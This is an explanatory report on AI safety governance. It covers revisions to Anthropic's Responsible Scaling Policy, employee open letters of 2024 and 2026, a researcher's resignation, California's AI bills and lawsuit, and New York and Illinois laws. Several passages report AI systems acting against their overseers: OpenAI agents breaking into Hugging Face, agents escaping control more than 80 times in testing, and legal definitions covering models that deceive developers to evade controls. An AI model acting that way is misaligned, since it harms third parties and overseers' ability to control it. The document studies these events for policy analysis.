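| 1.0, September 2023 | To "pause the scaling" or delay new models when safeguards fell behind | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
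| 2.2, May 2025 | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | If a rival passed, or would soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | No fixed condition, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead with a high-risk system |

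Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing level 3 protections whatever other companies do. The old policy would have required it to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by states, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt these stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The change is also in tension with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

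In exchange, the company offers more information. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report that covers its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it decided to continue. If that decision depends partly on how its risks compare with those of its rivals, the board and the trust must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to automate attacks on its own systems so that they find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, keeps this structure.

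Much of this still depends on Anthropic's own judgement. An outside assessor must review a Risk Report only if the model passes a very high capability threshold and the company has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund compared the arrangement to a company "grading its own homework". A third party does, however, check each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

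### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

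Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government had not. Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. He wrote that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 and took "significant responsibility" for it. One of his reasons was that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities in question, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this had led the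 company to make an unreasonable decision, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

This is a serious problem with any company that tests itself. Removing the penalty is one way to deal with it, and giving the decision to an outsider is another. Karnofsky wanted outside review but was reluctant to require it soon. He worried that a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company with great credibility, leaving it little recourse if the criticism was unfair. He also doubted that there were enough suitable reviewers without ties to Anthropic's staff.

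Karnofsky defended part of the old policy's record, saying he believed that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed many departments to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. In his account, the goal worked because it was difficult but achievable, while the higher security goals were so far out of reach that they gave staff little idea of what to do next. He has direct knowledge of this, but he is also assessing his own work. One commenter disputed the success, estimating that a determined person could get round any model's safeguards in about ten hours. The commenter acknowledged having thought about the question for only about five hours.

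Karnofsky also did not think a pause would have worked as a warning. Because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, he expected other people to see a lone pause as "crying wolf" and rivals to see it as an opportunity. He could imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he could not define them well enough in advance to promise it.

### Had Anthropic broken a promise?

Critics and defenders disagreed about how firm the old commitment had been. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the people who devised it. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had made a binding commitment. The early wording partly supports both sides. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards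 fell behind, a line that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted when it reported the change. But when Anthropic addressed the British government, it chose the pause as the policy's most notable feature, which is hard to reconcile with "implicitly".

The most detailed accusations appeared in the comments on Karnofsky's post. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company. This commenter had also warned the employees that security against state attackers was unachievable, and said they dismissed the warning. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such claims but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. Hubinger maintained that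 the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the text could later be revised was a separate matter. His critics answered that a company has not committed itself if it can change the terms whenever they become inconvenient.

One commenter argued that Anthropic should have used the occasion to campaign loudly for a pause by everyone, instead of treating a lack of political will as beyond its control. Another complained that hardly anyone had mentioned that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, as did Karnofsky through his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Karnofsky's reasons may still be sound, but few readers could check his account of what happened inside the company.

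Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. Even so, they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since publishing a worrying report attracts much less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should lobby for it more actively than it had.

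### How the 2023 arguments held up

Hubinger's plan partly succeeded. Companies adopted frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have since required companies by law to publish them. Anthropic says the voluntary policies informed those rules, a claim that suits the company but that Williams and Freund broadly share. However, Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. He found that policymakers were much more willing to require what companies already did. In 2026, Hubinger wrote that the original plan had depended on regulation that he now considered extremely unlikely.

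Hubinger had been right that companies would accept limits on future models more easily than on present ones. But companies eventually build those future models, and the limits then apply. By early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and the company changed the policy before keeping it required any sacrifice. Hubinger had also been confident that careful engineering could make tests of dangerous capabilities reliable. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that even a well-run test may not show whether a model is dangerous in practice.

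Campos's criticism looks stronger in hindsight. He had warned in writing that vague thresholds would cause trouble and that rivals' behaviour would become a reason to continue. Both happened, although Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking its exception. Anthropic also adopted something close to one of his remedies by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It matters that his criticism is dated, because people easily misremember what they predicted. In comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another post about the change, readers could not agree on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, had ever had any faith in the policy.

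Campos's main remedy, a numerical limit on risk, is still unproven for AI. If a large trial cannot establish whether a model would help an attacker, experts will also struggle to estimate the probability of an attack. Campos had anticipated this objection and replied that nuclear engineers began making such estimates when they too understood accidents poorly. His own figures were rough estimates from forecasters and researchers he knew, who put the annual chance of human extinction from a level 3 system at several percent, and up to 5%. Anthropic has applied level 3 safeguards since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but a year or two without one would be likely even at those odds, so this is little evidence either way.

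One commenter thought that advocates should have asked governments directly to slow AI development. Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no appetite among policymakers for slowing AI immediately. The commenter also estimated that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into tests and conditional commitments, though others thought that figure was too high.

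## Open letters by AI company employees, 2024 and 2026

AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks and helped to write the White House commitments. Their employees set out their own terms in open letters in June 2024 and July 2026. The 2024 letter asked companies to stop silencing staff who criticised them over safety. The 2026 letter asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed that letter.

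### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused anyway. Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

Outsiders often depend on staff to tell them when a company breaks a voluntary commitment, so the agreements mattered to legislators too. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* cited Vox's documents that summer. In a letter that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, a member of Congress gave OpenAI until 15 August to say whether it had removed the restrictive terms and to supply any new wording. The member's staff had already asked for records twice in July. Despite its announcement in May, OpenAI had apparently not yet given this member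 a text to check.

### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

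The signatories argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they need not tell the public. Staff are therefore among the few people who can hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements often let them complain only to the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories. (California has since given AI company staff some protection.) They asked companies to accept four principles:

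1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
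4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. For example, an engineer who believes that managers skipped an important safety test must first use the company's anonymous channel, if it has an adequate one, and may publish the details only if that channel fails. Without such a channel, the engineer may go straight to the public. The signatories did not specify who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed, and the engineer and the company could easily disagree.

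The first principle is the easiest to check because any departing employee can read the contract. None of the four principles has a deadline or a named person or body to check compliance.

### What the companies changed

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Post (2024) that the company had a proven record of holding back products until the necessary safeguards were in place. The signatories complained that outsiders could not verify such claims without help from staff.

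OpenAI had released its former employees from non-disparagement clauses before the letter appeared, so Vox and its sources deserve the credit for that change. In July 2024, after the letter, Anthropic acknowledged in reply to a question on an online forum that some former staff had signed such clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use the clauses in a way that would discourage staff from raising these concerns in public. This promise closely matches the letter's first principle, but the forum question was the more immediate prompt, and the dispute at OpenAI had already made such clauses embarrassing. Google DeepMind does not appear to have made a comparable promise, and no company seems to have adopted all four principles.

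### Pacing the Frontier

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

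The signatories did not describe these tools. Any agreement to slow down would need a way to check that the other parties were complying. thezvi pointed to research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggesting that anyone with enough information about a model's internal calculations can reproduce them exactly. An inspector could in principle rerun part of the calculations a company reported and check whether the results matched, though a treaty would need much more than that.

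akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on launch day. It had 1,134 people on it, of whom 267 were anonymous. That evening Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quoted, used LinkedIn to estimate what share of each workforce had signed.

| Employer | Signatories in the launch-day copy | Estimated share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
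| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

The estimate for Google is probably too high, because Trask seems to have divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. thezvi noted that senior people signed at a much higher rate than the averages suggest. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total soon rose to 1,293, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, which listed DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories. The programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 in early August.

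Nanda signed both this statement and the 2024 letter, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI by 2024 and worked at Anthropic by 2026. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the White House commitments as an official, signed as a consultant to Anthropic.

People signed for different reasons. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for preparing to slow down but is much weaker evidence of how many people wanted to slow down soon.

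Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Encode's support is notable because it had been on bad terms with OpenAI. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that Encode had accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Nine months later both organisations backed the same statement.

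### Did company support strengthen the demand or absorb it?

Anthropic announced that it supported the petition and cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The argument that this helped is that the letter drew broad support. thezvi thinks it got so many signatures because it called only for preparation, used the word "pace" rather than "pause", and did not spell out the full danger, so people who disagreed about how bad things were could all sign it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises the industry, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people should heed. A commenter on thezvi's post who sometimes speaks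 to policymakers thought such credible public signals were very useful because they give officials cover to act. Company support also makes it harder to dismiss the signatories as a disgruntled minority.

Critics thought the 2026 statement asked too little of the companies. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Next Web thought this criticism was forceful because the signatories included chief executives who set the pace. Another commenter on thezvi's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded that its board bring back Altman in 2023. The 2024 letter had asked for specific changes in how companies behaved, while the 2026 statement made its only request to a government that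 was reluctant to hand decisions to international bodies.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the statement's wording clause by clause. He thought the phrase "To realize AI's potential" framed a technology that could kill everyone as a good thing needing a little extra care. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He suggested saying that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", but still called the statement progress. thezvi agreed that Soares's wording was better but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. Some signatories also wanted more. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and called for binding oversight now, which the statement does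 not request.

Altman gave the critics some evidence the day after the launch, when he told reporters, "We helped participate in the language on that," according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SmarterX. It is unclear whom he meant by "we". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the help to OpenAI, while Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed it to OpenAI researchers. Researchers who later signed would naturally have suggested wording, but if the company's lawyers or communications staff edited the text, it would be partly a company document. Soares assumed that communications teams had fought over the wording, but he offered no evidence. Without an earlier draft, outsiders cannot tell whether a company removed a stronger demand.

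On balance, company support strengthened the statement's warning more than its demand. It is now harder for politicians to claim that the people building AI see no serious danger. But endorsing the statement did not commit Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, the first name on the list, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The endorsements would have meant much more if the companies had promised to do that by a certain date.

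Critics also suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026), a signatory from Google, replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who signed was sincere. He may well be right about his colleagues, but a company can benefit from a statement that its employees signed sincerely. Companies also disagreed about what was in their interest. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

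### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its basic knowledge, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He concluded that Anthropic was in the same race. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press while expressing fear in private. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he urged researchers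 at AI companies to "call for different conditions". He suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between rivals or a temporary industry-wide ban on some kinds of progress.

Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and others called the posts "broadly accurate" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concluded that the two had never really disagreed about the facts, since Amodei accepted much of the warning and then published a plan to keep building. That description of the plan is a little unfair because it also proposed limits on the rate of progress, but Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone.

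The plan came four days after the resignation and included a promise, which Altman matched, to take in embedded assessors. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the executives' calls for a slowdown came after Coxon's warning. The timing suggests that Coxon added to the pressure, but there were other causes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. *Pacing the Frontier* also had not asked for embedded assessors.

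The two endorsements are the only company actions that clearly trace to the July statement. The idea they supported was not new to Anthropic, which had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In Congress, Ted Lieu, who supported a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch", linked the statement to the bill, but this does not show that the statement won it any votes. In mid-September, opposition from President Trump, whose government the signatories had asked for help, was still one of the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

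### Staying, leaving quietly and leaving in public

Some insiders stay because they think a less careful person or company would take their place. Coxon said the prevailing belief at Anthropic was that nobody else would behave responsibly, so the company had to build the technology itself despite the risk. Others stay to work on safety. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team that develops ways to oversee AI systems, wrote in support of *Pacing the Frontier* that the problem was tractable but needed more time. Staying also preserves some influence over the employer. thezvi urged employees to organise soon because he expected them to lose their leverage over time.

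These reasons are difficult to test, and they are convenient for people with valuable shares. Still, some employees have stayed and criticized their companies publicly. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. When Encode made its allegation against OpenAI in 2025, Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking. He was still at OpenAI in July 2026, though no longer in that post. The three dismissals at OpenAI that October may make others more cautious.

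People who leave quietly rarely explain why, so their reasons are harder to establish. The 2024 letter lists confidentiality agreements, the threat to vested equity and fear of retaliation among the reasons for leaving quietly. Two of its signatories had already left OpenAI and still withheld their names. Some people also leave because they hope another developer will be better. Coxon seems to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for this reason, and apparently he made no comparable protest at the time.

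People who resign publicly can speak without an employer's approval, and they can attract enormous attention. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. But people who leave also lose their access, so their information gradually goes out of date, and the company can hire a replacement. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation alone would not slow the race, but he hoped to add one more insider's voice to the warnings. Leike had joined Anthropic by 2026 and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee there.

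## California's AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

While AI company employees were writing open letters, California's legislature was trying to turn some of the same safety promises into law. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

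### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that probably no released model had reached. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

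The bill also required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident, and it protected staff who reported dangers. Much of this resembled what companies had already promised at the White House and in Seoul, but SB 1047 meant that a court, rather than the company itself, could decide whether the company had done enough.

### The letters for and against

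Anthropic's position in July 2024 was "support if amended". It objected to letting the attorney general penalise a developer for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked and officials might enforce the wrong ones. It proposed that the state sue only after a catastrophe, and that the court then consider how good the company's safety plan had been. Companies could keep improving their methods and would pay heavily if those methods failed. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak a deterrent for the scale of the harm.

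Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. The August amendments removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying about compliance. They also lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". The attorney general could now seek fines only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat, but could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct earlier. The bill kept its audits, shutdown requirement and whistleblower protections. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and Anthropic did not fully endorse it. His letter weakened the claim that no frontier developer could work under such a law.

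OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wanted the federal government to set the rules for frontier models because of their importance to national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill. He also pointed out that leaving the state would not exempt a company from the bill, which covered any developer doing business there.

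Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former OpenAI researchers who had signed the letter on the right to warn, publicly answered Kwon within days. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely. They added that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that there was an actual bill. They also rejected the argument for waiting for Congress, which had shown little willingness to act and could override California's law later. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. The two men's account of why they left depended on inside knowledge, but anyone could have made their argument about Congress.

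On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms and take reasonable precautions. Their view carried weight because some of them would have had to do the testing. OpenAI opposed the bill that its signatories were backing, though it later endorsed the employees' statement of July 2026.

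Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public false confidence if smaller models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting. He set up a working group of experts instead, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

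### Voluntary commitments as an argument against the law

Wiener often argued that SB 1047 only required large developers to do what they had already promised. That was a good answer to anyone who called testing impractical. But opponents could make the obvious reply that a law was unnecessary if companies were already testing their models.

OpenAI came close to making this argument on 29 August 2024, as the bill was clearing the legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic had just signed voluntary agreements to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their new models before release. Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. He did not mention SB 1047, but the connection was obvious. The agreements covered research and testing, and had no equivalent of the bill's audits, liability or whistleblower protections.

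In his veto message, Newsom called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and rejected the idea that California had no role. He did not claim that voluntary commitments were enough, so the veto is weak evidence that the companies' promises prevented a law, although he may have had other reasons that he did not put in writing.

OpenAI made the argument more directly against SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Decoder reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to "gut" the new bill by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on evaluations. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only submitted comments.

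OpenAI was reasonably concerned about having to comply with several overlapping sets of rules. But because the federal agreements were voluntary, OpenAI's proposal would have let a company replace a legal duty with a contract it had negotiated itself. Legislators accepted only a limited version in SB 53, which lets the state recognise a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as California's.

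### SB 53 compared with the promises

Newsom's working group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on its recommendations for more transparency. The bill became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

| Subject | What companies had promised | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as enacted |
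|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To publish one, with thresholds of their own choosing | Write a protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days |
| Dangerous models | Not to deploy a model above their own risk thresholds (Seoul) | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban on release |
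| Incident reports | To share information about risks, with no deadline | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Little; Anthropic limited its use of non-disparagement clauses | Protection for employees, including many contractors | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel |
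| Outside audit | Testing by outsiders, on the company's terms | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | None | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework rule gives a company's promises legal force but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer that publishes a lax framework has less to follow than one that publishes a strict framework, and either can weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. Anthropic had in any case written a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

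The law does prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. It also prohibits a large developer from making such statements about whether it is following its framework. None of the earlier pledges had an equivalent rule that a state could enforce.

SB 53 gives the public limited information about incidents. Incident reports go to officials, who publish only anonymised summaries. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an AI system could break into another company's servers without hurting anyone and not meet that part of the definition. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

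SB 53 adopts some of the whistleblower protections proposed in the 2024 letter. It bans contracts that stop covered staff from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to send monthly updates to anyone who uses the anonymous channel. But it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing safety risks. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger might have only California's general whistleblower law, the kind of protection the letter's signatories had found inadequate. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside assessors, whereas the signatories had asked for protection for staff who went public after other channels failed.

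The penalties fell most sharply. For a company earning just over $500 million a year, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A 10% fine under SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million for any model the bill covered, although the state could have imposed it only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state act earlier, for example when a company fails to publish its framework.

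Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and said it would formalise what leading developers already did. That fairly describes what the bill could achieve, since it gave companies less reason to abandon those practices when competition increased. It also suggests how much legislators gave up to reach agreement. An earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in the final weeks.

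In an early dispute over compliance with SB 53, the Midas Project claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) quoted the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the law required companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. But companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague framework is harder to violate. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. According to Jenner & Block, the office had already planned to hire an AI expert and technical investigators.

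### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature initially went further than California. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to SB 53 before she signed it that December. The final version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

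Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California removed from SB 53. A developer that must pay for an audit in Illinois can also show the results to regulators in other states. Meanwhile, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to override such state laws altogether.

### California's laws on auditors

California returned to auditing in 2026. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes as the first US regulatory framework for AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, originally from January 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.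 They must keep their reports for ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials, known as independent verification organisations.

Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, said the bill put into law one of the main recommendations of Newsom's experts, as La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry could not be left to assess its own work, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

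OpenAI and Anthropic backed the two laws. A sceptic would say they gave up little by doing so, since most of the new duties fall on auditors, and developers can decline an audit or use one to defend themselves in court. This concern about legal protection is not new, because an early version of SB 813 offered certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The companies' support is therefore weak evidence that they would accept compulsory audits.

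The case for welcoming their support is that compulsory audits need competent, independent auditors, and a state can set standards for them before it requires anyone to hire one. Newsom moved in that direction nine days after signing the laws. His executive order brought forward some of their deadlines by about a year. It also told state officials to consult experts and recommend stronger rules within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas under consideration:

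- requiring frontier developers to host an independent verification organisation on site
- having such organisations verify the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- creating a shutdown mechanism for frontier models, which outsiders would check regularly
- counting a loss of control such as the Hugging Face attack as a critical safety incident.

SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, had also required two of these, a shutdown capability and outside audits. Newsom objected in 2024 to the bill as a whole, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about either measure, but the attack had made both easier to defend. The companies' response to these proposals will reveal more about their attitude to outside checks than their support for SB 813 did. The order asks only for recommendations, and most of them would need new legislation.

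Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts California's move towards binding rules with AI executives' endorsement of self-regulation in Washington at the same time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

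The state mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable. In its complaint, it says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta blames a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean that 80 cyberattacks took place.

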